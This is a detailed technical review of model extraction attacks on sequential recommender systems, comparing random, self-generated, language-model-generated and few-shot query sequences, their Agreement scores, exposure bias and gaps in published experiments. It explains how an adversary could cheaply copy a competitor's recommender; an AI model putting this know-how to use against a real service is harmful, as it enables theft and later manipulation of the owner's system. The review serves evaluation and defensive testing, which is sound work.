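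The closest evidence comes from Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*. They trained SASRec and GRU4Rec, an older recurrent model, twice on each of four datasets, changing only the random seed. On MovieLens-1M, Recall@20 differed by less than half a percent between the two versions, but their recommendation lists were quite different.

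They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two lists together. Two lists of 20 that share 14 items contain 26 distinct ones, so their Jaccard index is 14/26, or 0.54, while their Agreement is 70%. For a single pair of lists, the conversion is

Agreement = 2J / (1 + J).

When J is an average over many users, the formula gives an upper limit for the average Agreement. Converted in this way, their results are:

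| Dataset | SASRec, Agreement@20 at most | GRU4Rec, Agreement@20 at most |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 73% | 52% |
| MovieLens-100K | 66% | 58% |
| Foursquare, Tokyo | 42% | 28% |
| Foursquare, New York | 43% | 15% |

The Foursquare datasets record visits to places and have far larger catalogues than MovieLens, which may be why the versions agree less there.

The 2021 SASRec copy on MovieLens shared 66% of its target's top ten recommendations. If the owner trained the model twice and the two versions shared only about 70%, the copy would be nearly as close to the target as a retrained version, and calling it one-third wrong would be misleading. The comparison is loose because Betello and colleagues looked at the top 20, used different software and had only one pair of seeds per model. Still, it suggests that Agreement figures between 60% and 80% are more impressive than they look.

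A copy can also agree with the target more than a second version of the target would, because the copy learns from the target's own recommendation lists, including the accidental recommendations in them. These matter as much as the sensible ones to someone planning to manipulate the target.

*Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022) found that removing a single interaction from the training data changed the top-ten lists of all users, even though overall accuracy stayed about the same. *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021) raised the same concern about random seeds in matrix factorization, an older method that doesn't use the order of a person's choices.

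*From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026), a drug research paper, gives an example of a proper control. The researchers trained one model with three seeds to predict which molecules bind to which proteins. Average precision hardly varied, ranging from 0.908 to 0.922. But when each version picked its ten best molecules for a protein from a list of 468, any two versions shared only about 2.2 picks on average. Tied scores explained almost none of this difference, since breaking ties differently within one version left about 9.94 of the ten picks unchanged. An extraction study could run the basic version of this control by training each target once more with a different seed.

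### What Agreement leaves out

Agreement ignores order within the top K. If the copy in the film example had returned its five films in reverse, with *Dune* first and *RoboCop* last, Agreement@5 would still be 60%. Yue and colleagues partly address this by also reporting Agreement@1, the share of users for whom both models rank the same item first. Their best MovieLens copy had an Agreement@1 of 57.1% and an Agreement@10 of 74.7%.

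Betello and colleagues propose a measure that counts order throughout the list, called *finite rank-biased overlap* (FRBO). It takes the overlap between the two top-1 lists, then the two top-2 lists, and so on down to K, and averages these shares with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step:

FRBO@K = (1 − p)/(1 − pᴷ) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (items in both top-d lists)/d, summed over d = 1 to K.

With p = 0.9, the copy in the film example scores 0.58. With its list reversed, it scores 0.25.

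The average also doesn't show which users the copy serves badly. An Agreement@10 of 60% could mean that everyone gets six of the target's ten items, or that 60% of people get all ten and the rest get none. Yue and colleagues made versions of Beauty that kept only users and products with at least five, six, seven or eight reviews. Agreement@10 was 13 to 16 points higher on the strictest version than on the loosest for all three models. Part of this difference may come from the smaller catalogue, but it suggests indirectly that copies do worst for people with short histories or unusual tastes.

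The choice of test histories also matters. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity relative to a particular set of inputs, and note that an adversary who plans to attack with altered inputs needs the copy to match the target on those inputs. An adversary who wants to insert two products into a customer's history therefore needs high Agreement on the altered history. High Agreement on ordinary histories suggests this but doesn't guarantee it.

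### A checklist for reading extraction results

- Look for Agreement as well as Recall or NDCG. Recall alone can't show that a model has copied anything.
- Find out how many items the researchers ranked. If they used 100 random ones, read Recall@10 as "in the top tenth of the catalogue".
- Check K and the catalogue size before comparing Agreement between datasets.
- Look for a second training of the target with another seed. If there isn't one, don't treat 100% as the natural standard.
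- Be wary of small gaps between methods when each result comes from a single run.
- If manipulation is the worry, look for a measure that counts order, and for tests on altered histories.
- Ask for results by user group, especially for people with few recorded choices.

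## Random and self-generated query sequences

An adversary with no customer data can build query sequences by picking items at random or by using the target's recommendations to choose each next item. Yue and colleagues compared these two methods in 2021 and got better results with the second. Later experiments show that the better choice depends on the catalogue.

### Building the two kinds of sequence

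For a random sequence, the adversary draws each item from the catalogue with equal probability. On MovieLens, this might give *Fargo*, *Dumbo*, *Rocky* and *Psycho*. The adversary records a top-k list after each film, but the lists do not affect which films come next.

For a self-generated sequence, only the first item is random. The adversary draws each later item from the list that the target has just returned, which researchers call *autoregressive generation*. With invented lists of three films, it might go like this:

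| Step | History sent | List returned | Film drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Psycho* | *The Birds*, *Vertigo*, *The Shining* | *The Shining* |
| 2 | *Psycho*, *The Shining* | *The Exorcist*, *Alien*, *Carrie* | *Alien* |
| 3 | *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Alien* | *Aliens*, *Jaws*, *The Thing* | *Jaws* |

After three requests, the adversary has a history of four films and three lists to train the copy on. The adversary draws each next film from the whole list, because always taking the top film would make every sequence that starts with *Psycho* identical. Yue and colleagues found that favouring the higher positions worked about as well as choosing uniformly from all 100 items.

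Both methods yield the same number of lists for the same budget, so any difference between the copies should come from the histories or from chance.

### Why the target can imitate its own customers

The probability of a whole history is a product of next-item probabilities:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁).

A sequential recommender learns to estimate every factor except the first item's probability. If its estimates were perfect, someone could generate histories with the same statistical patterns as real ones by starting with each item as often as real customers do, then drawing each next item from the recommender's probabilities. Language models write text in much the same way, by predicting one word after another.

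The adversary can only approximate this. They don't see the target's probabilities, so they choose uniformly from its top 100 items and are as likely to pick the hundredth as the first. They can never pick a lower-ranked item, which excludes 97% of the MovieLens catalogue and 99.8% of Beauty at each step. They also start from a random item, while real customers presumably tend to start with a popular one. An unusual early choice then affects every later list.

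The copy can learn a lot from random histories, even though they don't resemble anyone's behaviour, because the lists it trains on are the target's real output. Yue and colleagues suggest that it learns which items tend to follow the last one clicked. For example, few people would watch *Fargo* and then *Dumbo*, but the target's list for that history may still contain several children's films.

### The 2021 results

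Yue and colleagues tested both methods on three models and three datasets, with 5,000 sequences and top-100 lists. The copy had the same architecture as the target. These are the Agreement@10 figures, with random sequences first and self-generated ones second:

| Dataset | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 60.5% / 74.7% | 51.6% / 66.2% | 48.8% / 59.3% |
| Steam | 64.2% / 72.2% | 55.6% / 70.2% | 49.0% / 66.7% |
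| Beauty | 51.1% / 42.5% | 21.3% / 35.7% | 4.3% / 29.1% |

Copies trained on self-generated sequences shared an average of 57.4% of the target's top ten recommendations, compared with 45.2% for copies trained on random sequences. The gap was wider for the single top recommendation, where average Agreement@1 was 48% with self-generated sequences and 32% with random ones.

Recall hardly differed between random and self-generated sequences. The copies kept about 94.8% of the target's Recall@10 with random sequences and 94.4% with self-generated ones, close to the overall 94.5%.

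*Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* repeated both methods as baselines in 2024. Every Agreement@10 figure was within about 2.5 points of the original, so the 2021 results were reproducible.

NARM's lead as a copy also held across target architectures, where it averaged 59.7%, compared with 54.8% for SASRec and 47.1% for BERT4Rec.

### Where random sequences win

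Random sequences gave a better copy than self-generated ones in one case in the 2021 table, NARM on Beauty, by 51.1% to 42.5%. Yue and colleagues write that self-generated sequences had significant advantages on all datasets, which is true of each dataset's average but not of this case.

The exception grew in 2025, when the *LLM4MEA* researchers reran both methods with 5,000 sequences. They replaced MovieLens with Games, a set of Amazon reviews of video games. Random sequences again come first:

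| Dataset | Items | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 13,046 | 69.0% / 74.8% | 72.0% / 76.3% | 58.4% / 72.9% |
| Games | 23,464 | 57.6% / 60.7% | 54.2% / 60.8% | 56.4% / 46.7% |
| Beauty | 54,542 | 62.6% / 32.1% | 64.1% / 59.7% | 70.1% / 24.4% |

Self-generated sequences did better than random ones for every model on Steam but worse for every model on Beauty. On Games, both averaged about 56%. Across all nine comparisons, random sequences averaged 62.7% and self-generated ones 56.5%, the reverse of the 2021 result. Replacing MovieLens with Games explains part of this change, since self-generated sequences had done well on MovieLens.

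Some later work leaves out the random baseline, which makes its results on large catalogues hard to judge. On Beauty, the NARM copy that Zhang, Li and colleagues trained on self-generated sequences in 2026 reached 46.8% Agreement, compared with the 38.1% they report for DFME. But Yue and colleagues had reached 51.1% in 2021 with random sequences and DFME's training method, on a target with almost the same Recall. Agreement can vary with the target, so this doesn't prove that random sequences would have scored higher, but it does make the missing baseline a serious gap.

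### Items that never come up

After the first item, a self-generated sequence contains only items that the target recommends, so items that the target rarely recommends rarely appear in the adversary's data. This skew is called *exposure bias*.

Recommenders optimized for accuracy often over-recommend popular items and neglect the rest of the catalogue (Pembek, Klenitskiy et al., 2026, *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective*). This skew can build up when an adversary feeds the target's recommendations back into it. Wang and colleagues found that self-generated sequences heavily favoured popular items and were repetitive, sometimes containing little more than a single repeated item.

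The random first items don't help much when the catalogue is large. If an adversary makes N random draws from n items, the expected share of the catalogue that they draw at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ᴺ.

With 5,000 self-generated sequences, the first items cover about 77% of MovieLens, 32% of Steam, 19% of Games and 9% of Beauty. Every other item has to come from the target's lists. The same number of random sequences, each with 50 items, contains 250,000 random draws, enough to include about 99% of Beauty's products at least once.

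On the Beauty dataset, *LLM4MEA* counted how many products a NARM target recommended for the first time at each step. With self-generated sequences, the target recommended almost no new products after 50 steps, while random sequences led it to recommend more of the catalogue.

This probably makes the copy match the target less well on real customers' histories. If a customer has bought an obscure hand cream that never appeared in the adversary's sequences, the copy could not learn what the target recommends after that cream, so it has to rely on the customer's other purchases. The average history contains nine products, so a few such gaps could change much of the recommendation list.

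LLM4MEA's generator also picks items from the target's lists, so it suffers from exposure bias. Adding random sequences raised its NARM Agreement@10 on Beauty from 40.0% to 63.9%, barely above the 62.6% that random sequences achieved alone. On Steam, the same change added less than four points.

### Realistic in one way, unrealistic in another

Yue and colleagues plotted the generated data against the original and concluded that self-generated sequences were much closer to it than random ones. The *LLM4MEA* researchers got a more mixed result by measuring two kinds of realism separately: how often each item appears, and how often each pair of items appears side by side. For both, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

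D = Σ P(g) log [P(g) / Q(g)],

where P(g) is the frequency of an item or pair g in the real data and Q(g) is its frequency in the generated data. A lower value means a closer match. Products that real customers often choose but the generator hardly ever produces add a great deal to the total.

They report only how much their own generator improved on the other two. For single items, its divergence was 65% lower than for self-generated sequences and 11% lower than for random ones. For pairs, it was 5% and 16% lower, respectively. These averages roughly imply that self-generated sequences had more realistic pairs than random ones but a much less realistic mix of items.

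Catalogue coverage could explain why the better query method differs between datasets. The target's recommendation lists include enough of the Steam catalogue for realistic pairs to be an advantage, but they leave out too many Beauty products. Consistent with this explanation, random sequences had the highest divergence on Steam for all three target models.

The query budget also affects which method works better. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 queries, self-generated sequences did better even on Beauty, by 36.4% to 32.6% for NARM and 12.5% to 3.6% for SASRec. If each query was a sequence of 50 items, the random sequences would have missed about 40% of the products, compared with 1% at the larger budget. Random sequences may need thousands of queries before their wider coverage helps, so a strict query limit could hurt them more than self-generated ones when the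 catalogue is large.

### From 4% to 70%

When Yue and colleagues used random sequences to copy BERT4Rec on Beauty in 2021, Agreement@10 was 4.3%. *LLM4MEA* reported 70.1% in 2025 with the same model, dataset and number of sequences. The other results changed far less between the two papers.

They do point out something unusual about this target. They shuffled the items in each history and checked how much of the target's top 100 stayed the same:

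| Model | Beauty | Games | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 74.0% | 68.3% | 70.4% |
| SASRec | 80.1% | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| BERT4Rec | 98.6% | 98.2% | 65.7% |

For BERT4Rec, random sequences beat self-generated ones only on Beauty and Games, the two datasets where it made almost no use of item order. This may help explain the result, because random sequences have no meaningful order and a copy of such a target doesn't need to learn any. It can't be the whole explanation for Beauty, though, because NARM was much more sensitive to order there and random sequences still beat self-generated ones by 30 points.

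It doesn't explain the low score in 2021 either, unless that BERT4Rec target paid more attention to order. Training seems a likelier cause. The *LLM4MEA* researchers trained their copies for 300 passes through the data and chose which version of each copy to keep by comparing it with the target's whole list. Yue and colleagues had compared each version with a single item from the list, a much noisier check that may have led them to keep a poor one. Longer training alone seems less likely to explain the jump, since the few-shot paper used 200 passes and still got only 5.1%.

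Nobody has tested these changes one at a time. Until someone does, a very low Agreement isn't proof that a recommender is hard to copy, because the tester may have trained the copy badly. A sensible test would use both random and self-generated sequences and choose the copy by comparing whole lists.

### Sparse data or a large catalogue?

Yue and colleagues suspected that Beauty was hard to copy because it has so few reviews per product, which is why they made the filtered versions with a minimum number of reviews. These are the Agreement@10 figures for copies trained on 5,000 self-generated sequences:

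| Minimum reviews, k | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.9% | 65.1% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 61.4% | 74.4% | 65.2% |
| 7 | 72.6% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 8 | 69.0% | 79.1% | 71.7% |

Agreement rose with density in every case except the last step for NARM. Yue and colleagues concluded that targets trained on denser data are usually easier to copy.

But filtering also removes products. *Unified Semantic and ID Representation Learning for Deep Recommenders* (2025) lists 12,101 products for a version of Beauty with a minimum of five reviews, compared with 54,542 in the main 2021 experiment. Yue and colleagues don't give the size of their filtered catalogues, but a similar reduction seems likely. With 12,101 products, the random first items alone would cover about a third of the catalogue instead of 9%. The improvement could therefore come from more data per product, fewer products to cover,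 or both.

The copy of SASRec gained the most from the first round of filtering, which probably also shrank the catalogue the most. It rose from 35.7% on the main version of Beauty to 65.1% with a minimum of five reviews. Raising the minimum from five to eight added another 14 points.

Comparing Steam with Beauty roughly separates the two explanations. Steam has 13,046 games, close to the size of the filtered Beauty catalogue, but about 320 interactions per game, compared with about 16 reviews per Beauty product. In 2021, Agreement was 5 to 16 points higher for the copies on Steam than for those on Beauty with a minimum of five reviews. Density seems to matter even when the catalogues are of similar size, although games and cosmetics also differ in other ways. A better test would keep the catalogue fixed and delete a growing share of the reviews at random.

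The density experiment also used only self-generated sequences, so it may partly measure exposure bias. In the 2025 rerun, copies trained on random sequences averaged 65.6% on Beauty and 66.5% on Steam, even though Steam has about fifty times as many interactions per item. Having a large catalogue with few purchases per product may therefore not protect a recommender from extraction.

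## Query sequences from language models and trained generators

Random histories cover most of the catalogue but don't resemble anyone's taste, while histories built from the target's own lists are more realistic but leave out many items. Two attacks from 2025 try to combine realism with variety. LLM4MEA has a language model pick each next item as a customer might. Sim4Rec trains a small network to generate histories and rewards it when the target and the copy disagree about them. Both produced closer copies than DFME, but much of LLM4MEA's improvement seems to come from the ordinary random sequences it mixes in.

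### How LLM4MEA builds a history

LLM4MEA builds each history from the target's lists, as DFME does. DFME draws the next item at random, while LLM4MEA gives the list to a language model (GPT-4o mini in the main experiments) and prompts it to choose as a user with certain tastes would. Suppose the history is *Psycho*, *The Shining* and *Alien*, and the list includes *Jaws*, *Toy Story* and *Aliens*. DFME is equally likely to pick any of the three. A language model will probably avoid *Toy Story* because it recognizes the titles.

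Long histories make the prompts expensive, and language models often make poor use of long inputs. LLM4MEA therefore shows the model only the first few and last few items. With a limit of six items, for example, the prompt would include only the first three and last three of a viewer's 40 films. *LLM4MEA* justifies this with the psychological finding that people remember the beginning and end of a list best. That finding is about human memory, though, and the middle of a history may be just as informative about someone's taste.

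Once the history reaches a set length, the language model also writes a short summary of the user's preferences, which is included in every later prompt. For the viewer above, the summary might mention suspense and horror in space. It is meant to keep the choices consistent, so that the user's tastes don't drift from horror to musicals over 50 steps.

The researchers added two corrections for bias. When they showed the language model 100 unrelated Beauty products, 70% of its choices came from the first 30 positions, so they shuffled each list before giving it to the model. To reduce exposure bias, they added random sequences generated without the language model.

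### How many of the sequences are random

LLM4MEA adds enough random sequences to cover an expected 90% of the catalogue. The number of draws this takes is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. The first draw always gives a new item. Once the adversary has seen 90% of the items, only about one draw in ten does. Adding up the expected waits for m different items out of n gives

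E[K] = n × [1/(n − m + 1) + 1/(n − m + 2) + … + 1/n] ≈ n × ln[n / (n − m)].

With m = 0.9n, this is n × ln 10, or about 2.3 draws per item. If every sequence holds 50 items and the total stays at 5,000 sequences, the random share is:

| Dataset | Items | Draws for 90% coverage | Random sequences | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 54,542 | 125,600 | 2,512 | 50% |
| Games | 23,464 | 54,000 | 1,081 | 22% |
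| Steam | 13,046 | 30,000 | 601 | 12% |

On Beauty, about half of the data from this "language model" attack would be the same as the random baseline's. Covering the Beauty catalogue would take about 626,000 draws, or two and a half times the budget.

### What the language model adds

The researchers also tested LLM4MEA without the random sequences, which makes it possible to compare the two ingredients with the mixture. These are the Agreement@10 figures with no real data and the same architecture for target and copy:

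| Target and dataset | Random only | Language model only | Both (LLM4MEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM, Beauty | 62.6% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| NARM, Games | 57.6% | 62.2% | 67.3% |
| NARM, Steam | 69.0% | 74.6% | 78.1% |
| SASRec, Beauty | 64.1% | 62.2% | 72.0% |
| SASRec, Games | 54.2% | 63.2% | 71.2% |
| SASRec, Steam | 72.0% | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| BERT4Rec, Beauty | 70.1% | 28.6% | 67.4% |
| BERT4Rec, Games | 56.4% | 53.2% | 51.2% |
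| BERT4Rec, Steam | 58.4% | 73.1% | 75.4% |

The mixture beats random sequences in seven of the nine cases. The exceptions are BERT4Rec on Beauty and Games, where the order of a history barely affects the target model's predictions. On Games, the mixture does worse than either of its components alone. This is hard to explain except by chance, which suggests that differences of a few points may not mean much.

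Replacing DFME's random draws with a language model's choices raised average Agreement@10 across all nine cases from 56.5% to 59.5%. Adding the random sequences to the language model's sequences raised it to 69.7%.

The three points are encouraging in that the language model did better than DFME in eight of the nine cases, but this comparison doesn't show which part of the design helped. The researchers did not test LLM4MEA without its memory or without the preference summary. Removing shuffling lowered average Agreement by 2.5 points. Shuffling makes the choices depend less on an item's position in the list, which makes them more like DFME's uniform draws.

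The missing control is DFME with the same random sequences added. In the SASRec results for Beauty and Games, mixing random and self-generated sequences did about eight points better than using either alone, so the two may give the copy different information. DFME might benefit just as much from added random sequences. If the language model's three-point lead carried over to the mixed data, DFME with random sequences would average roughly 67%, compared with 62.7% for random sequences alone. This is a guess, but the experiment would be inexpensive, so someone testing their own recommender should probably try it before paying for a language model.

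### An average gain of 51.9%

*LLM4MEA* reports an average relative improvement of 51.9% over DFME in Agreement@1. This average depends heavily on the cases where DFME scored very low. For BERT4Rec on Beauty, DFME scored 18.3% and LLM4MEA 63.0%, a relative gain of 245%. Random sequences scored 65.4% in the same case, an even larger gain over DFME.

The relative gains in the published results average about 50%, close to the reported figure, but only 7% without the three Beauty cases. Average Agreement@1 rose by 12.9 percentage points, from 48.4% with DFME to 61.3% with LLM4MEA. This is still a substantial improvement, but it includes the effect of the random sequences.

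### Does a better language model help?

The researchers repeated the NARM experiment on Beauty with three small open models, from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The last row shows the random baseline for comparison:

| Source of sequences | Agreement@1 | Agreement@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | 46.9% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8% | 60.3% |
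| Random only | 43.9% | 62.6% |

On Agreement@10, two of the four language models did worse than random sequences and the other two did barely better. On Agreement@1, all four beat random sequences by one to six points. This is a poor test of what a language model can contribute, because about half of the data was probably random. Steam would have been a better test because random sequences make up much less of its mixture.

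All four models are also old, and stronger ones may imitate customers better. In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving language models a person's past choices and asking them to pick which of five items the person had chosen next. Stronger models picked the right item more often. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 1,024 real examples also helped considerably, though GPT-5 and a larger Qwen model still outperformed it on a news dataset.

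These results don't transfer directly to extraction, because fine-tuning needs records of real choices, which a data-free adversary doesn't have. Wei and colleagues also asked the model to predict what a particular person would do, while LLM4MEA starts from a random product and invents the person as it generates the history. Better predictions of real people might make the invented histories more realistic, but no one has shown that this makes the copied model more faithful.

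### How realistic the simulated customers are

LLM4MEA's data matched real item frequencies much better than DFME's. The random sequences probably explain much of this improvement because they add items that the target seldom recommends. A language model with consistent tastes should most improve the pairs of neighbouring items, but LLM4MEA's pairs were only 5% closer to the real ones than DFME's.

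Results also varied by dataset. On Steam, LLM4MEA's data were closer to the real histories than any other method's for every target model tested. For BERT4Rec on Beauty, LLM4MEA's item frequencies were slightly less realistic than those of random sequences, but its item pairs were more realistic.

Research on simulated users gives some reasons for the weak result. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) describes two common faults of language models in this role: they accept recommendations too readily, and they favour popular items. LLM4MEA builds in the first fault by requiring a choice from every list, whereas a real customer may dislike all 100 items and leave. The second fault would worsen exposure bias, since the target's lists already favour popular items.

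*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) adds that researchers have rarely checked whether simulated users behave as instructed. Evaluations usually report overall satisfaction, which can hide a user who ignores their assigned preferences. LLM4MEA likewise measured the histories as a whole but did not check whether the choices in each history followed the written summary of that user's tastes. A simple check would be to swap the summaries of two simulated users and see whether their choices change.

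### What it costs

For the NARM target on Beauty, the language model processed 102 million tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) when it picked five items from each list. This took less than two hours and cost $7.69. Picking one item at a time would have cost about $38. *LLM4MEA* doesn't compare the Agreement of copies trained under these two settings, so the cheaper setting may produce a worse copy.

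Either sum is trivial for a company that wants to copy a competitor's recommender, but it covers only the language model and leaves out the cost of getting lists from a live service, such as the cost of creating thousands of accounts. An owner can't count on the price of language models to deter anyone, especially since random sequences need no language model and do nearly as well in some cases.

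### How Sim4Rec trains a generator

Sim4Rec resembles the image attack MAZE. It looks for histories on which the target and the copy disagree, because the copy learns little from histories on which they already agree. To find them, Wang and colleagues use a generator, a network that produces histories, which they train in two stages.

In the first stage, which they call *controllable sequence generation*, they collect histories from the target's lists as DFME does, but change the odds of drawing each item. An item that has appeared f times in the histories so far gets a weight of 1/(f + 1) if f is below three. A separate formula sets the weights of more frequent items. If the item is already in the current history, its weight is halved. With only three films to choose from, the odds might be:

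| Film | Earlier appearances | In this history? | Weight | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jaws* | 0 | No | 1 | 63% |
| *Alien* | 2 | No | 1/3 | 21% |
| *Psycho* | 1 | Yes | 1/4 | 16% |

These penalties favour neglected items and make repetition less likely, but they can't add items that the target never lists. Wang and colleagues then train the generator, a small recurrent network, to predict each next item in these histories. Because the generator scores the entire catalogue, it can in principle choose items outside the target's lists.

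The second stage, *reinforced adversarial distillation*, sets the generator against the copy. The generator writes a batch of histories, the target returns its lists, and the copy learns to match them. The generator's reward is the disagreement between target and copy, so it learns to write histories that the copy still gets wrong. In symbols, the two networks play the game

max over G, min over S: distance[T(u), S(u)],

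where G is the generator, S the copy, T the target and u a history written by G.

MAZE relies on tiny changes to inputs, which are impossible with item numbers, so Sim4Rec uses reinforcement learning instead. Training makes item choices that led to a high reward more likely. To save computing time, Sim4Rec gives every item in a history the reward for the finished history, which makes it harder for the generator to learn which items caused the disagreement.

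As the generator produces new kinds of history, the copy may forget what it learned from earlier ones. Sim4Rec therefore keeps a memory bank of old histories and mixes them with the new ones during training. In the published settings, the bank holds up to 100 batches of 128 histories, or 12,800 in total. This is hard to reconcile with a budget of 1,000 queries. If one query meant one history, the budget would run out after about eight batches, leaving the generator very few rounds to learn from. The bank might contain repeats, or a "query" might cover more than one history. This ambiguity makes Sim4Rec's efficiency difficult to judge.

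### Where Sim4Rec does better

Wang and colleagues tested Sim4Rec on MovieLens, Steam and Beauty with 1,000 queries, using NARM and SASRec but not BERT4Rec. These are the Agreement@10 figures, with DFME first and Sim4Rec second:

| Target → copy | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM → NARM | 68.9% / 71.0% | 61.1% / 64.2% | 36.4% / 39.8% |
| NARM → SASRec | 54.9% / 58.5% | 51.2% / 56.1% | 33.4% / 36.9% |
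| SASRec → SASRec | 50.2% / 72.3% | 50.2% / 64.5% | 12.5% / 24.2% |
| SASRec → NARM | 35.4% / 64.4% | 18.7% / 57.9% | 7.5% / 19.2% |

Sim4Rec did better in all twelve cases, by an average of about three points when the target was NARM and 21 when it was SASRec. Wang and colleagues suggest that a SASRec target helps Sim4Rec generate better histories.

The DFME baseline may also have been unusually weak against SASRec. When Yue and colleagues used a NARM to copy a NARM in 2021, Agreement averaged 63% with 5,000 sequences, and the rerun reached 55% with 1,000 queries. But the rerun's NARM copies of SASRec averaged only 21%, while the 2021 NARM copies averaged about 60% across all targets. A smaller budget should lower Agreement, but it's odd that the drop was so much larger for one target. Some of Sim4Rec's largest gains may therefore be due more to how this version of DFME was trained than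 to adaptive queries.

Sim4Rec also beat a method called DFKD in every case, even though DFKD uses the target's internal parameters. Access to those parameters should give an adversary an advantage, so DFKD is probably poorly suited to the task.

### Which part of Sim4Rec matters

Wang and colleagues removed each stage in turn. Averaging their results over the three datasets and both kinds of copy gives these Agreement@10 figures:

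| Method | NARM targets | SASRec targets |
|---|---|---|
| DFME | 51.0% | 29.1% |
| Sim4Rec without the first stage | 39.7% | 35.8% |
| Sim4Rec without the second stage | 47.4% | 44.5% |
| Full Sim4Rec | 54.4% | 50.4% |

The first stage matters more. Without it, the generator starts with no information about what a history looks like, and the copies of NARM are much worse than DFME's. In a plot of the Steam data, adversarial training alone also produced histories unlike the real ones. Learning from histories that no customer would have doesn't help much with real customers, even though disagreement is easy to find in them.

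Sim4Rec beats DFME against NARM only when it uses its second stage as well as its first, but against SASRec the first stage brings most of the improvement. Part of the improvement may come from how the copy learns from the lists, because Sim4Rec and DFME use different training formulas and Wang and colleagues did not test the formulas separately.

Removing the penalty on frequent items lowered average Agreement by 6.6 points, about as much as removing the adversarial stage (6.5 points). Removing the penalty on repeats lowered it by 4.9 points. Both penalties require only a count of the items used so far, so a tester could add them to DFME in a few lines of code.

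On MovieLens, too few passes through the first-stage histories left the generator unable to write realistic ones, while too many made it overfit and hindered the adversarial stage. The memory bank also worked best at a medium size. An owner can tune these settings against their own model, but an adversary would have to use queries to tune them or rely on settings from another dataset.

### The comparison nobody has run

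No published experiment compares LLM4MEA with Sim4Rec, and their separate results aren't comparable because the budgets differ and each team trained its own targets. In 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues returned to drawing items from the target's lists and compared their attack only with DFME and one other older method. Wang, Song and colleagues also use a generator to avoid needing real data, but one of their targets, LightGCN, doesn't use the order of a person's choices.

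A useful comparison would give every method the same number of lists and train every copy in the same way. It should also include a version of DFME that adds random sequences and Sim4Rec's two penalties. This version would need fewer resources than either new attack and may be nearly as good.

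## Using a small sample of real interaction data

An adversary with some real customer histories can use them to generate more convincing fake ones or train the copy on them directly. *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* takes the first approach. With 10% of the target's training data, its copies were closer to the target than DFME's in all nine cases tested, but in five of them the gain was 1.2 percentage points or less. The two largest gains were on the Beauty dataset and may have come more from random items than from real data.

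### Learning what customers pick

The few-shot method starts by comparing each real choice with what the target would have recommended at that point. Suppose the sample includes a viewer who watched *Alien*, *Aliens*, *Sleepless in Seattle* and *The Terminator*. The adversary checks whether each next film was among the 100 that the target listed:

| Films so far | Next film | On the target's list? |
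|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | *Aliens* | Yes |
| *Alien*, *Aliens* | *Sleepless in Seattle* | No |
| *Alien*, *Aliens*, *Sleepless in Seattle* | *The Terminator* | Yes |

The rows marked "yes" train a *sampler*, a small attention network that learns which listed item a person would pick. It combines the metadata and position of each item in the person's history into a summary of their taste. It then scores each listed item by how well the item's embedding matches that summary, and turns the scores into probabilities. In the first row, *Aliens* is the right answer among the 100 listed films. DFME would give every film a 1% chance of being drawn, while a well-trained sampler might give *Aliens* 6% and a musical almost nothing.

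All the rows, including those marked "no", train a second module that predicts whether the next choice will be on the list at all. It takes the taste summary e and calculates

ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^−(W·e + b)),

where W and b are learned, and the e being raised to a power is the usual constant. If the module expects a listed choice, the sampler picks one. Otherwise, the method draws an item at random from the whole catalogue, which reduces exposure bias.

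The second module learns when people choose a film outside the list, but not which film they choose. The real viewer may have had a reason for choosing *Sleepless in Seattle*, whereas a made-up viewer who leaves the list can be given any of the 3,416 films in MovieLens.

The paper excluded the real histories from the copy's training to make the comparison with DFME fair. A real attacker would have no reason to exclude them, so the results may understate what an attacker could do with the same sample.

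### Queries that the budget leaves out

To sort the real histories, the adversary needs a list from the target for every real choice. The few-shot paper counts only made-up sequences as queries, so these lists don't appear in its budget of 5,000. If the sample contains a tenth of all interactions, the extra lists come to roughly this many:

| Dataset | Lists to sort the real sample | Lists from 5,000 made-up sequences |
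|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 100,000 | up to 1,000,000 |
| Steam | 420,000 | up to 250,000 |
| Beauty | 35,000 | up to 250,000 |

Sorting the sample takes a modest number of extra lists on MovieLens and Beauty. On Steam, it would take more lists than the rest of the attack, so the few-shot method and DFME did not have equal access to the target there. With 1% of the data, the number of lists for Steam falls to about 42,000.

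### Results with a tenth of the data

These are the Agreement@10 figures with the same architecture for target and copy, DFME first and the few-shot method second:

| Dataset | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 74.0% / 75.2% | 66.4% / 73.3% | 60.5% / 60.9% |
| Steam | 69.8% / 76.9% | 70.4% / 71.1% | 66.4% / 66.9% |
| Beauty | 41.0% / 65.1% | 36.1% / 37.1% | 28.5% / 52.0% |

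The average gain is 7.3 points, but NARM and BERT4Rec on Beauty account for nearly three quarters of the total gain. The five smallest gains are hard to distinguish from noise because they are smaller than some of the differences between the results of the paper's DFME rerun and those of the 2021 original.

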